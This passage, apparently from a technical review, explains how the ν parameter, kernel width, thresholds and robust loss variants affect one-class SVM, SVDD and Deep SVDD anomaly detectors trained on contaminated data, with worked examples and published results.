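ν affects the detector in two ways. It caps the weights, which shapes the scores, and it determines where the threshold falls. A user can separate these effects by fitting with one ν, keeping the scores and then choosing another threshold. *K⁴* (2025), a study of anomaly detection in system logs, describes the most straightforward rule, which is to flag a new point if its anomaly score exceeds a fixed percentile of the training scores, such as the 95th.

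This helps when the training data are contaminated. At ν = 0.10, the 20 anomalies in the example can hold at most a fifth of the total weight, which limits their influence on the scores. Lowering the threshold until only the 30 lowest-scoring training points fall below it then removes most of the false alarms that ν = 0.10 would cause. After the threshold moves, ν no longer bounds the fraction of training points outside the boundary.

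The procedure assumes that the scores rank the anomalies below the normal points. If they don't, changing the threshold only trades false alarms for missed anomalies, or the reverse.

The best basis for a threshold is a set of verified normal points that were not used to train the detector. With 1,000 such points and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the user would set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The actual rate on similar data would probably be between 0.5% and 1.7%. For a target of 0.1%, the user would need many thousands of verified points to get comparable precision.

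Training scores are less suitable, partly because many points lie exactly on the boundary. In the postal-digit experiment at ν = 0.05, raising the threshold very slightly would increase the rejected share from 1.4% to 10.6%, so no threshold on the training scores would reject 5%. *K⁴* also notes that the anomaly scores of one-class SVMs typically have a sharp edge near zero and a long tail, which makes it risky to derive a threshold from a standard bell curve.

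Contamination becomes a problem again when a threshold is reset on unlabelled traffic. If 5% of the traffic is anomalous and the rule flags the top 1%, the detector can catch at most a fifth of the anomalies. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) tests such rules on a detector of synthetic speech. On clean data, a percentile rule raised the detection rate from 60.1% to 70.7% and the false-alarm rate from 0.7% to 1.2%. On contaminated data, a rule based on the median and the typical distance from it performed better than the percentile rule. It detected 62.3% of synthetic recordings at 5% contamination and 57.1% at 10%, but failed at 25% and above.

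In the same study, the old threshold gave 20.2% false alarms on data where the scores of real and synthetic speech overlapped heavily. Resetting the threshold brought false alarms back to about 1%, but detection fell to about 1.5%, so an operator watching only the alert rate would have wrongly concluded that the reset had worked.

*Rethinking Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Multiple Thresholding* (2024) replaces the single cut-off with two estimated thresholds, one for clear inliers and one for clear outliers. It does so because, as the share of outliers grows, the mean of the data shifts towards them and the scores of the two groups overlap.

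### How kernel width changes what ν does

With a narrow kernel, the model can accept the region around a small group of anomalies. Suppose the 980 normal connections are of ten kinds, with 98 of each, and the 20 anomalies are near-copies of one another, as attacks from a single tool might be. Suppose also that the kernel is narrow enough that similarity is about 1 between connections of the same kind and about 0 between connections of different kinds.

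The one-class SVM then gives each of the eleven groups the same total weight, 1/11 or about 0.09, because that brings the weighted average of the images closest to the origin. At ν = 0.10, the cap allows the anomalies a total weight of up to 0.20, so it doesn't restrict them. Every group scores 0.09, which is also the threshold, so the detector accepts all of them and would accept the next attack from the same tool. The anomalies fall outside only if the cap holds their total weight below 1/11, which requires ν above 0.22.

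If the kernel is wide enough that the ten normal kinds all resemble one another but still don't resemble the anomalies, the data form two groups. Without a cap, each group would get half the weight. At ν = 0.10, the cap limits the anomalies' total weight to 0.20, so they score 0.20 and the normal points score 0.80. The detector therefore rejects all 20 anomalies, as it would at any ν above 0.04.

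In this simplified setting, an isolated group containing a fraction ε of the data stays inside the boundary unless ν exceeds ε times the number of separate groups, counting the anomalies as a group. Real similarities lie between 0 and 1, so the rule is only approximate, but it explains why ν = 0.02 fails here at both widths even though it equals the contamination rate.

In the toy figures from Schölkopf and colleagues, either narrowing the kernel or lowering ν made the boundary respond to the stray points in the corner. Narrowing the kernel reduced the fraction of points outside the boundary from 47% to 38%, whereas lowering ν reduced it to 3%.

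A kernel that is too wide makes the boundary too loose. Tax and Duin fitted SVDD to a banana-shaped set of points. When the width was about the size of the whole dataset, the boundary was nearly a sphere and enclosed empty space around the points. With a small width, it followed minor details of the sample.

A target false-alarm rate determines either ν or the width, but not both. To settle the other, Tax and Duin add a penalty on the volume of the accepted region. They scatter artificial outliers evenly through a sphere around the data and minimise

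λ × (fraction of support vectors) + (1 − λ) × (fraction of artificial outliers accepted).

The user chooses λ, and Tax and Duin used ½, which gives both errors equal importance. The method requires a lot of computation when there are many features, because nearly all the artificial outliers land far from the data. Lengthening a box's edges by 10% multiplies its volume by 2.6 in 10 dimensions and by nearly 14,000 in 100. For handwritten digits reduced to about 30 features, Tax and Duin needed 100,000 artificial outliers.

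Contamination makes this criterion less reliable. A tight cluster of anomalies occupies very little volume, so accepting it barely increases the second term, while rejecting it increases the first by adding support vectors. The criterion can therefore favour a narrow kernel that accepts the cluster.

In 2000, Schölkopf and his co-authors left choosing the kernel width as an open problem for anyone who wanted an easy-to-use method. Englhardt, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022) write in *Efficient SVDD sampling with approximation guarantees for the decision boundary* that there are many heuristics for setting C and the width without labels, but still no established method. Refitting at several widths and comparing the fraction of support vectors with ν is a useful check. If the fraction is far higher than ν, many points are exactly on the boundary, and the kernel may be too narrow.

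### Estimating the contamination rate from unlabelled data

Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, propose a method called γGMM that estimates the contamination rate without any labels. It works in four steps:

1. Ten different detectors, including a one-class SVM, score every point, so that each point becomes a list of ten scores.
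2. A mixture model groups points with similar lists, allowing a few large groups of normal points and many small ones.
3. The method ranks the groups from most to least anomalous and estimates the probability that the top one, two, three and so on are all anomalies.
4. It adds up the sizes of the groups that may be anomalous, weighted by these probabilities, and obtains a distribution over possible contamination rates.

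The user supplies two probabilities, one that the data contain no anomalies and one that more than 15% are anomalies. Both default to 1%.

On 22 datasets, the mean of this distribution differed from the true contamination rate by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.033 and 0.036 for the two best of 21 alternatives. The probabilities it assigned were also within 5 percentage points of the observed frequencies in more than 76% of cases. Estimates were less accurate on some datasets, including the KDDCup 1999 intrusion data.

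An average error of 2.6 percentage points is large compared with a contamination rate of 2%. With an estimate of 4.6%, the model in the 1,000-point example would flag 46 points, at least 26 of them normal. An equally large error downwards would put the estimate at zero. The method can help to distinguish 2% contamination from 15%, but it is little help in choosing between 1% and 3%.

Perini and colleagues also measured the effect on detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged points that are anomalies with the share of anomalies that the detector flags. Using the estimate instead of the true rate lowered F1 by about 12% on average, though the effect varied widely between datasets. In a quarter of cases the estimate gave a higher F1 than the true rate, because the detectors had ranked some points wrongly and a slightly wrong threshold compensated. The comparison used only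 the detectors that did best on each dataset with the true rate, so an ordinary user may see a larger drop in F1.

Operators of many similar machines may know the contamination rate for one of them. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis (2022), in *Transferring the Contamination Factor between Anomaly Detection Domains by Shape Similarity*, use that rate to estimate the rate for another machine. Their method, TRADE, removes the known share of anomalies from the first machine's scores, then finds the threshold on the second machine's scores that leaves the most similarly shaped distribution. It assumes that normal scores are distributed similarly on both machines.

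The tests of TRADE used 206 pairs of datasets covering water use in shops, ice on wind turbines and traffic from household devices infected by botnets. TRADE's average error was 0.060, against 0.075 for copying the known rate, and the average F1 score rose from 0.29 to 0.32. Copying was more accurate in 63 pairs. In the botnet data, the second device always had 1% contamination, while the first had between 3% and 25%. When the two rates differed most, two simpler methods that did not use data from the first device were more accurate than TRADE.

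Both methods consider only contamination rates up to 25%. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) notes that studies of contamination typically cover rates from 0% to 20%. Neither range covers cases like the full KDDCup 1999 data, most of which comes from a flood of attack traffic.

Even knowing the exact contamination rate would not show how much the contamination harms a detector. Donné and colleagues raised the contamination in data from server machines and found that the damage to a neural detector varied greatly from machine to machine. The damage tended to be worse when the anomalies were spread out than when they were clustered, though the correlation was modest (0.40 over 30 measurements). This pattern may not hold for a one-class SVM with a narrow kernel, which can accept an entire tight cluster of anomalies as normal.

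### What the default settings do

In the Python library scikit-learn, *OneClassSVM* has a default ν of 0.5, the same value given in the documentation for version 0.6.0 (then called scikits.learn). This default allows up to half the training data to fall outside the boundary, and on a large dataset with a reasonable kernel width the detector will use most of that allowance. In the 1,000-point example, a detector that rejects 500 points, including all 20 anomalies, also rejects 480 of the 980 normal points, or 49%. Few users could want this as a final detector, so the default is useful only as a placeholder.

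Scikit-learn provides the raw scores and the threshold separately, so the threshold is easy to change. The weights used to compute those scores add up to νN, not 1, so a threshold chosen at one ν cannot be reused at another.

PyOD, a Python library of anomaly detectors, wraps the same code but moves the threshold automatically. Its ν also defaults to 0.5, but a separate setting, `contamination`, determines the threshold and defaults to 0.1. With that default, the detector flags the most abnormal 10% of the training points, even if the user changes ν to 0.02. In the example this means 100 points, of which at least 80 are normal. The high default ν is easier to defend here because it limits the influence of anomalies on the scores, but it also makes at least half the training points support vectors, which slows scoring.

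The libraries also differ in their default kernel width. Both set the width s through a parameter gamma, which equals 1/s². PyOD sets gamma to 1 divided by the number of features. Scikit-learn did the same until version 0.22, and now also divides by the variance of the data. With ten features and a variance of 10,000, the width is about 3 in PyOD and 316 in scikit-learn. Two connections that differ by 20 units in one feature then have a similarity of practically zero in PyOD and 0.996 in scikit-learn. PyOD's default can therefore make the kernel far too narrow when the data are unscaled.

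Rescaling the features to a variance of 1 makes the two defaults agree, but anomalies affect the variance. If 2% of the values of a single feature lie ten standard deviations from the rest, they nearly triple its variance and make scikit-learn's default kernel about 1.7 times as wide. Scaling by the median and quartiles avoids most of this distortion if the user then sets gamma by hand.

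## Choosing a robust variant

A one-class SVM can reject as many points as ν allows and still accept about half of the anomalies. In *How to Introduce Expert Feedback in One-Class Support Vector Machines*, Lesouple, Baudoin and colleagues (2021) fitted one to 485 two-dimensional points, 35 of them anomalies. They set ν to 0.1, above the contamination rate of 7%. Their precision and recall figures imply that the detector rejected 48 points, the most ν allows, and that only 17 of these were anomalies. The other 31 were normal, and the detector accepted the remaining 18 anomalies.

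Robust variants try to fix this by changing how the method treats slack. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* lists modified losses and outlier-resistant formulations as one of three main ways researchers have tried to improve these detectors. It also finds that sensitivity to parameters and difficult optimisation remain problems. Both problems arise with nearly every variant below.

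### A penalty that never levels off

In the plain one-class SVM and SVDD, the penalty on a point outside the boundary grows in proportion to its slack, without limit. As the ten-point example showed, one distant point can therefore move the centre of the SVDD sphere far from the rest of the data when the kernel is linear.

Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, attribute the outlier sensitivity of two-class SVMs to the same defect, since their penalty is also convex and unbounded. A convex penalty that has started to rise can never level off, so a bounded loss, which stops growing once a point is far enough outside the boundary, cannot be convex.

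Losing convexity is a real drawback. Chang and colleagues show that SVDD becomes convex once R² replaces R as the variable, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. Without convexity, a solver can settle on a poor solution with no indication that it is poor.

Some one-class SVMs penalise the square of the slack, which makes them more sensitive to outliers because an outlier's weight grows with its distance. *One Class Restricted Kernel Machines* (2025) describes two earlier fixes for these least-squares detectors. One replaces the squared loss with a bounded correntropy loss. The other uses an adaptive loss with a shape parameter that lets it imitate several standard robust losses. The paper also proposes its own detector, based on a different family of kernel models.

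Scores under the Gaussian kernel are never negative, so a point's slack can't exceed the threshold ρ and its penalty is already bounded. Outliers still get the maximum weight, though, which a robust variant can remove.

### Capping the penalty

The simplest bounded loss is the ramp. It follows the ordinary penalty up to a cut-off s and stays flat from there:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νN)) Σᵢ min(ξᵢ, s)

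The ramp equals the ordinary penalty minus a second copy of it that starts s further out. Irofti, Rusu and Pătraşcu, in *Anomaly Detection*, a set of lecture slides based on a 2018 method by Tian and colleagues, use this to fit the detector in rounds:

1. Start from some w and ρ, such as the plain solution.
2. Find the points whose slack exceeds s, and replace the subtracted copy of the penalty by its tangent at the current solution.
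3. Solve the resulting problem, which is convex and closely resembles an ordinary one-class SVM.
4. Repeat until the solution stops changing.

No round can raise the objective. At the end, every point beyond the cut-off has zero weight, so moving it further out changes nothing.

The same cap works for SVDD. Take the ten training points from earlier, at 0 to 8 and at 100, with a linear kernel, and stop counting slack at 100 (in squared distance). The best solutions are:

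| ν | Centre without the cap | Centre with the cap | Accepted range with the cap | Training points outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 4 | 0 to 8 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 4 | 0.5 to 7.5 | 0, 8 and 100 |
| 0.4 | 25.75 | 4 | 1.5 to 6.5 | 0, 1, 7, 8 and 100 |

The centre is now in the middle of the ordinary points at every setting, and the radius falls from 50 to 4 at ν = 0.1. Moving the outlier to 1,000 would make no difference.

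However, the cap changes what ν means. At ν = 0.2 the limit is two points outside the boundary, but three lie outside, and at ν = 0.4 five lie outside instead of four. A slightly tighter boundary adds slack only for points short of the cut-off, so νN limits only the number of those points, and any beyond the cut-off are additional. Someone who adds a cap but keeps a ν chosen to cover the anomalies will therefore reject more normal data than intended.

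The cut-off s is a new setting, and the kernel determines how much its value matters. With the linear kernel at ν = 0.1, any s from about 4 to 2,480 gives the range 0 to 8. A smaller s makes the best sphere exclude ordinary points too, and a larger s makes it stretch to 100 again. With a Gaussian kernel of width 8, which compresses large distances, the cut-off applies to similarity scores and the usable range is only about 0.03 to 0.14.

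### Where the search starts

The table shows the best solutions, which the algorithm may never reach. At ν = 0.1 the plain sphere runs from 0 to 100 and every point has zero slack, which is below the cut-off, so the first round changes nothing and the search stops. At ν = 0.2 the points at 0 and 100 each have a slack of 49.5. This is still below the cut-off, so the search again stops without changing anything.

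A better starting point solves this. Suppose the user first fits plain SVDD at ν = 0.4, where the outlier has a slack of nearly 5,000 and the point at 0 has one of about 120. Both exceed the cut-off. Refitting at ν = 0.1 without them gives a sphere around 1 to 8. The point at 0 is now only just outside, so it is included again, and the next fit gives a sphere around 0 to 8. A high ν can work well for the first fit, though it is a poor final setting, because it forces the detector to leave some points outside the sphere. It is also sensible to run several starts and keep the solution with the lowest objective.

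Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2024) present a solver for any capped loss in *Robust Support Vector Data Description with Truncated Loss Function for Outliers Depression*. It keeps a separate copy of each point's slack and alternates between adjusting the copies and adjusting the sphere, with a growing penalty for any mismatch between them. For the ramp loss, the solver updates each copy by setting a small slack to zero, reducing a moderate one by a fixed amount and leaving a large one alone. They prove that the procedure converges under certain conditions on its step sizes, though not necessarily to the best sphere.

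Other bounded losses level off gradually. The rescaled hinge loss has the form 1 − exp(−η × slack), up to a constant, where η sets how quickly it flattens. Xing and Ji (2018), in *Robust one-class support vector machine with rescaled hinge loss function*, fit it with half-quadratic optimisation, which alternates between fitting the detector and setting each point's penalty weight in proportion to exp(−η × slack). At η = 1, the weight is 1 for a point with no slack, 0.37 for a slack of 1, and 0.007 for a slack of 5.

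*Support Vector Data Description Based on Rescaled Hinge Loss* applies the same approach to SVDD, and *Robust one-class classification with support vector data description* uses it with a mixture of two exponentials. The second paper emphasizes that training produces the weights, so they don't have to be computed in advance. This is convenient, but the weights then depend on the early fits, so an outlier with no slack in the first fit keeps its full weight in the second.

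### Charging by the point

Instead of capping the penalty, a method can charge a flat price for every point outside, whatever its distance. El Azami, Lartizien and Canu (2014), in *Robust outlier detection with L0-SVDD*, minimise

R² + C × (number of points outside).

C is now a squared distance, and excluding a point is worthwhile if it reduces R² by more than C. In the ten-point example, excluding 100 reduces R² by 2,484, and then excluding 0 or 8 reduces it by only 3.75, so any C between those values gives the range 0 to 8. The relation C = 1/(νN) no longer holds, so a value of C carried over from plain SVDD has no particular meaning here.

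Minimising a count exactly requires searching through combinations of points, so El Azami and colleagues replace the count with the sum of log(γ + ξᵢ). Their algorithm starts with equal weights, fits a weighted SVDD, resets each weight to 1/(γ + ξᵢ) and repeats. It can stall as the ramp does. With C = 10 and γ = 1, the optimal sphere under the count-based objective runs from 0 to 8. But any C above 1 makes the first fit a hard boundary, so all the slacks are zero, the weights stay at 1, and the algorithm stops with a sphere from 0 to 100. Rescaling the data changes which values of C and γ work.

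L0-SVDD was tested on 25 artificial points with added outliers, and then on brain scans of 29 healthy subjects, with a separate detector for each location in the brain. Some scans contained artefacts. In a test with a lesion simulated where the training data were bad, L0-SVDD found the lesion with an overlap score of 53% (100% would be a perfect match), while an SVDD with confidence weights computed beforehand scored 0%. The difference is large, but it comes from a single simulated lesion.

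Trimming directly sets the maximum number of excluded points, m. The detector searches for the smallest sphere, or the hyperplane farthest from the origin, that excludes no more than m points, with a hard boundary around the rest. With m = 1, the ten points again give a centre of 4 and a radius of 4.

Trimming can also remove a tight group of anomalies. In the earlier example with 980 normal connections of ten kinds and 20 near-copies of one attack, the plain one-class SVM with a narrow kernel needed a ν above 0.22 to reject the attack. Trimming can reject it with a limit of only 20 removed points, the true number of anomalies. Removing the 20 attacks lets the hyperplane move away from the origin, and no other choice of 20 points removes a whole group.

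A budget of 19 would not help, because the one remaining copy would take on the weight of the whole group and the detector would accept all 20. Trimming can therefore fail badly when the number of outliers is underestimated. *An outlier map for Support Vector Machine classification* (2010) found something similar with a two-class SVM that discards the most outlying points before training. When four outliers were added to one class, keeping 90% of the data was not enough, because the trimmed share was smaller than the share of outliers. Trimming more gave protection but slightly reduced accuracy on clean data.

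Kanamori and colleagues quantify this kind of limit with the breakdown point, the largest amount of contamination at which the fitted classifier still carries information about the clean data. They derive it exactly for a robust two-class SVM and give a simple formula for parameter values that guarantee robustness. For plain SVDD with a linear kernel, the breakdown point is zero, since one point can move the centre any distance.

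### The "robust" and "eta" one-class SVMs

In *Enhancing One-class Support Vector Machines for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Amer, Goldstein and Abdennadher (2013) proposed two variants that act on the slack of suspected outliers. Both keep the solution sparse, meaning few points become support vectors.

Their robust one-class SVM gives every point a fixed slack in advance:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ

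subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − λDᵢ for every training point.

Dᵢ is the distance of the point's image from the average of all the images, scaled so that the largest is 1. The objective no longer penalizes slack, so points far from the average are unlikely to become support vectors. The problem stays convex, so the user does not have to choose a starting point carefully.

This variant drops ν, and with it any limit on how many points fall outside the boundary. A support vector meets its constraint exactly, so its score is ρ − λDᵢ, which puts every support vector away from the average below the threshold and outside the boundary. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that the detector could in theory label every point an outlier, and this can happen easily. For the ten points, with a Gaussian kernel of width 8, λ = 1 and exact distances, the ordinary points score between 0.76 and 0.96, the outlier scores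 almost zero, and the threshold is about 1.00, so all ten are labelled outliers. The labels are useless, but the scores still rank the points very well, so it is better to use the scores and set the threshold separately.

It also assumes that normal data surround a single centre, so a small but legitimate group of connections far from the average gets the same large slack as an attack would.

The eta one-class SVM has a switch ηᵢ for each point, which is 1 if the point's slack counts and 0 if it doesn't:

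minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + Σᵢ ηᵢξᵢ

subject to at least βN of the switches being on.

In the eta version, the user sets β, the share of points to keep. Each unit of slack adds a penalty of 1, and since the weights also sum to 1, this penalty is high enough to enforce a hard boundary around the kept points. The method is therefore a form of trimming that can remove up to (1 − β)N points.

Amer and colleagues first relax the problem into a convex one, but solving it takes a lot of computation, so they use an iterative method. It starts with all the switches on, fits the detector, keeps the βN points with the least slack and fits again. As printed, the method cannot rank the points in the first round, because with every switch on, the boundary is hard and every slack is zero. An implementation has to break the tie some other way, and the tie-breaking rule may affect the result.

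They compared the variants on four datasets, fitting and testing on the same data. The scores below are AUC, the probability that a random outlier ranks as more anomalous than a random normal point.

| Dataset | Points | Outliers | Plain | Robust | Eta | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 233 | 3.4% | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Shuttle | 46,464 | 1.9% | 0.994 | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.989 |
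| Breast cancer | 367 | 2.7% | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Satellite | 4,486 | 1.9% | 0.860 | 0.886 | 0.854 | 0.900 |

The plain version beats the robust version on two datasets and the eta version on two. Ionosphere has only about eight outliers and breast cancer about ten, so small differences on these datasets mean little. AUC also ignores the threshold, so it can't show whether the boundary is in the right place, which is what an outlier budget is supposed to control.

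The gain in speed is much clearer. On the shuttle data, the plain detector had 21,374 support vectors and took 747 seconds, while the eta version had 8 and took 4 seconds.

### Making isolated points cheap to exclude

Another approach is to compute a weight wᵢ for each point before training and multiply the point's slack by it. Leaving a low-weight point outside the boundary then adds little to the objective. In SVDD, this changes the upper bound on the point's dual variable from C to wᵢC. The rest of the problem is unchanged, and it remains convex.

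Density-weighted SVDD, as Chen and colleagues describe it, bases the weight on the distance dᵢ from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour:

wᵢ = 1 − dᵢ / (largest such distance in the training set)

In the ten-point example with k = 1, each ordinary point's nearest neighbour is 1 unit away, and the outlier's is 92 units away. The ordinary points get weights of 0.99 and the outlier gets zero. At ν = 0.1, the sphere is again centred on 4 with a radius of 4. This method doesn't require choosing a cut-off or a starting point.

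The formula always gives the most isolated point a weight of zero, even in clean data. More generally, it puts only a small penalty on excluding points near the edge of the normal region. *A weighted one-class support vector machine* (2016) does this by design, with weights that fall as a point gets closer to the edge of the data.

The cost of that can be high. Shi, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Detection Using Improved Support Vector Data Description in Wireless Sensor Networks*, compared several versions on sensor readings:

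| Data | Plain SVDD | Density-weighted SVDD | Improved density weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor node 12 | 98.2% | 71.2% | 98.8% |
| Sensor node 17 | 99.2% | 85.4% | 99.4% |
| Pond water quality | 68.5% | 71.7% | 91.3% |

The figures are accuracies. On node 12, density-weighted SVDD rejected 29% of the normal readings, compared with 2% for plain SVDD, and also missed more outliers. The improved version estimates density with a Parzen window, using distances that account for the spread and correlation of the features. It did about as well as plain SVDD on the two sensor nodes and far better on the pond data, so the method of measuring density evidently matters as much as the decision to weight by density.

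### Why density weights favour a dense group

A density weight reflects how close a point's neighbours are, and it takes no account of whether those neighbours are normal. Suppose that the ten-point example has three anomalies, at 100, 100.5 and 101, instead of one, and that k is 2. Each anomaly now has its two nearest neighbours within 1 unit. So do the ordinary points from 1 to 7, but those at 0 and 8 have to look 2 units away. The weights come out as follows:

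| Points | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 0 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.5 |
| 100 and 101 | 0.5 |
| 100.5 | 0.75 |

The point with the largest penalty for exclusion is an anomaly. At ν = 0.25, which matches the contamination rate, weighted SVDD accepts everything from 3 to 100 and rejects the ordinary points at 0, 1 and 2. Plain SVDD accepts everything from 1 to 100.5 and rejects only one ordinary point, so the weights make the result slightly worse.

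The weighting fails once the group has more than k members, because each member's k nearest neighbours are then all inside the group. If someone plants k + 1 identical points, those points have neighbour distances of zero and get the highest possible weight, 1, while normal data with any natural variation get less. Raising k above the size of the largest suspicious group restores the protection, but it also lowers the weights of small groups of legitimate activity.

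Trimming does not have this bias. If it is set to remove three points, it removes all three anomalies and returns the range 0 to 8. If it is set to remove two, it discards 0 and 1 and keeps every anomaly, because the smallest interval that holds ten of the twelve points runs from 2 to 101. A capped loss adds a penalty for each excluded point, so excluding a group of three adds three times the penalty of excluding one. A cut-off that works against scattered errors can therefore be too high for a cluster.

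Chen and colleagues saw the weakness of density weights in a test with 300 normal points in a circular cloud and 40 noise points, half of them scattered and half clustered:

| Method | Noise points rejected, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Plain SVDD | 7 |
| Density-weighted SVDD | 22 |
| SVDD with a capped loss (three versions) | 40 |

The 18 points that density weighting missed all belonged to the 20-point cluster. Of the values of k tested (5, 10, 15 and 20), only 20 reaches beyond that cluster. On a second, banana-shaped set with a cluster of 30 points, density weighting rejected 9 of the 40 noise points. The capped versions rejected 35 to 38 of them, but also 13 to 16 normal points.

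### How large the gain is on real data

That test is useful for showing that capped losses cope with a C that is too high, but it does not show how a well-configured plain SVDD would have done. Chen and colleagues chose C for every method from ten values between 0.05 and 10. Plain SVDD can leave at most 1/C points outside the boundary, so the lowest value allows only 20, and rejecting all 40 noise points would have required a value of 0.025. The four values from 1 upwards all give plain SVDD the same hard boundary. A capped loss avoids the 1/C limit because points beyond the cut-off don't count towards it.

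They also used eight standard datasets and added anomalies disguised as normal data, at five noise levels from 10% to 50%. The score is the geometric mean of the share of normal points accepted and the share of anomalies rejected, so a detector that tossed a coin would get 50. A few of the 40 results show the range:

| Dataset and noise level | Plain SVDD | Density-weighted | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|
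| Ecoli, 10% | 77.5 | 77.5 | 86.1 |
| Iris, 50% | 60.2 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Blood, 50% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| Balance scale, 20% | 68.6 | 68.7 | 66.6 |
| Ionosphere, 40% | 83.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 |

The ramp loss beat plain SVDD in 36 of the 40 cases, and its average lead over all 40 was 2.7 points. The improvement is consistent but modest, and it doesn't make a poor detector good. On the blood data at 50% noise, both methods did worse than chance. On ionosphere, plain SVDD was slightly ahead at the two highest noise levels, where a robust method should have helped most. In a second series, which included some labelled anomalies in training, plain SVDD also did better on the iris data at 10% and 20% noise.

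It is hard to tell from these results how much the shape of the loss below the cap matters. Chen and colleagues tried both a logarithmic curve and the straight ramp, and the two had identical scores on this measure in all 80 cases across both series. Such exact agreement is odd for averages over ten random repetitions, especially since the two losses' F1 scores sometimes differed.

### What the user still has to supply

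None of these variants removes the need to know something about the contamination. They ask for it in different forms:

| Variant | Settings besides the kernel | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp loss | ν and the cut-off s | How far out an anomaly lies, and a good starting point |
| Rescaled hinge loss | ν or C, and the rate η | The same, though the cut-off is gradual |
| L0-SVDD | C and γ | How much one anomaly inflates the sphere, in squared distance |
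| Eta one-class SVM | β | An upper limit on the number of anomalies |
| Robust one-class SVM | λ | A separate way of setting the threshold |
| Density-weighted SVDD | C and k | The size of the largest group of anomalies |

Extra parameters also make tuning slower. For each kernel width, Chen and colleagues tried 10 settings of plain SVDD and 200 of the ramp version. They chose the best by grid search, which they note may take too long on large datasets. An operator with unlabelled data has a more basic problem because there is no score for comparing settings.

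If the operator can bound the number of anomalies, trimming and the eta version use that bound most directly. The bound should be generous, because one remaining copy of an anomaly can cancel the benefit of removing the others. A ramp loss suits contamination that lies clearly apart from the normal data. Density weights are reasonable for isolated faults, such as occasional bad readings from a sensor, but a poor choice where one cause can produce many similar anomalies. In every case, the plain detector is also worth fitting at a higher ν, because it is quick to fit and gives the other methods a starting point. If it rejects the same points as a robust variant, the variant may be unnecessary.

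Labelling a few points can improve detection more than using a better loss, but only if the right points are labelled. Lesouple and colleagues built a detector that uses both labelled and unlabelled data, with a separate outlier fraction for each. They gave it labels for 20 normal points and 10 anomalies from the set of 485, and kept the fraction for the unlabelled points at 0.1. The number of anomalies detected rose from 17 to 19 with one choice of labelled points, and to 21 with another.

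## Soft boundaries in neural one-class detectors

A kernel fixes how alike any two data points are, and the robust variants above change only the penalties. Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) trains a neural network to compute the features, so training can change which points are alike. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) introduced it partly because kernel methods scale badly. The computation needed for all the similarities grows at least with the square of the number of training points, and a kernel detector has to store its support vectors. Deep SVDD stores only the network and the sphere.

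### Two objectives and a fixed centre

The network turns each input x into a vector φ(x; W), where W stands for the network's adjustable weights. Its task is to map normal data close to a centre c. A training point's anomaly score is its squared distance from that centre, dᵢ = ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖², so a high score is suspicious here. The soft-boundary version solves this problem:

minimise R² + (1/(νN)) Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ − R²) + weight decay

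The first two terms are those of ordinary SVDD with C = 1/(νN). Weight decay is a small penalty on the size of the network's weights.

Ruff and colleagues also propose a simpler objective, One-Class Deep SVDD, for training data that are mostly normal:

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ + weight decay

This version has no ν and no radius, so the user must set a distance threshold separately. It is the soft-boundary problem at ν = 1, where a radius of zero is optimal and only the mean distance remains.

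Training the soft-boundary version takes five steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and keep the compressing half as the starting network.
2. Run training data through this network once and fix c at the mean of the outputs.
3. Train the network for five epochs (passes through the data) with R fixed.
4. Hold the network fixed and find the best R with a one-dimensional search.
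5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The radius and the weights usually differ in scale, which is why Ruff and colleagues update them in turn instead of together.

Ruff and colleagues tested both versions of Deep SVDD on images, treating one class at a time as normal. On handwritten digits, the average AUC was 94.8% for the simpler version, 93.5% for the soft-boundary version and 91.3% for kernel SVDD. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the averages were 64.8%, 63.3% and 64.8%, in the same order. All the training images came from the normal class, so the experiment doesn't show whether the soft boundary helps when the training data contain outliers. Ruff and colleagues suggest that the clean data may explain why the simpler version did slightly better than the soft-boundary one.

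### What remains of the bound on ν

Ruff and colleagues prove that ν is still an upper bound on the fraction of training points outside the sphere and a lower bound on the fraction on or outside it. With the network held fixed, the best R² is around the νN-th largest of the N squared distances from the center, for the same reason that the one-class SVM's threshold is around the νN-th lowest score.

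The bound holds immediately after a radius update, for the distances used in that update. It can fail during the next five epochs, when the distances change while R stays fixed. More seriously, the network can reduce a contaminating point's slack to zero by moving the point inside the sphere.

Suppose nine ordinary points have squared distances of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and one contaminating point has a squared distance of 4. At ν = 0.2, at most two of these ten points can lie outside the boundary. When several radii are optimal, the table uses the middle one.

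| | Contaminating point at 4 | Contaminating point moved to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Points outside | The contaminating point and the ordinary point at 0.9 | The ordinary points at 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Objective, without weight decay | 2.45 | 0.85 |

In both cases, two points lie outside the boundary, as ν permits. Moving the contaminating point inside cuts the objective by about two thirds, but both rejected points are then normal. Kernel SVDD cannot move an outlier's image in this way, although it can move its centre towards the outlier.

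The soft boundary even directs training towards anomalies in the data. With R fixed, only points outside the sphere add to the slack term and affect the network's next update, which pulls them towards the centre. If 5% of the data are anomalies, ν is 0.05 and the starting network places every anomaly farther from the centre than any normal point, only anomalies contribute to the slack term. A higher ν brings in normal points too, which is another reason to fit with a high ν and set the threshold separately.

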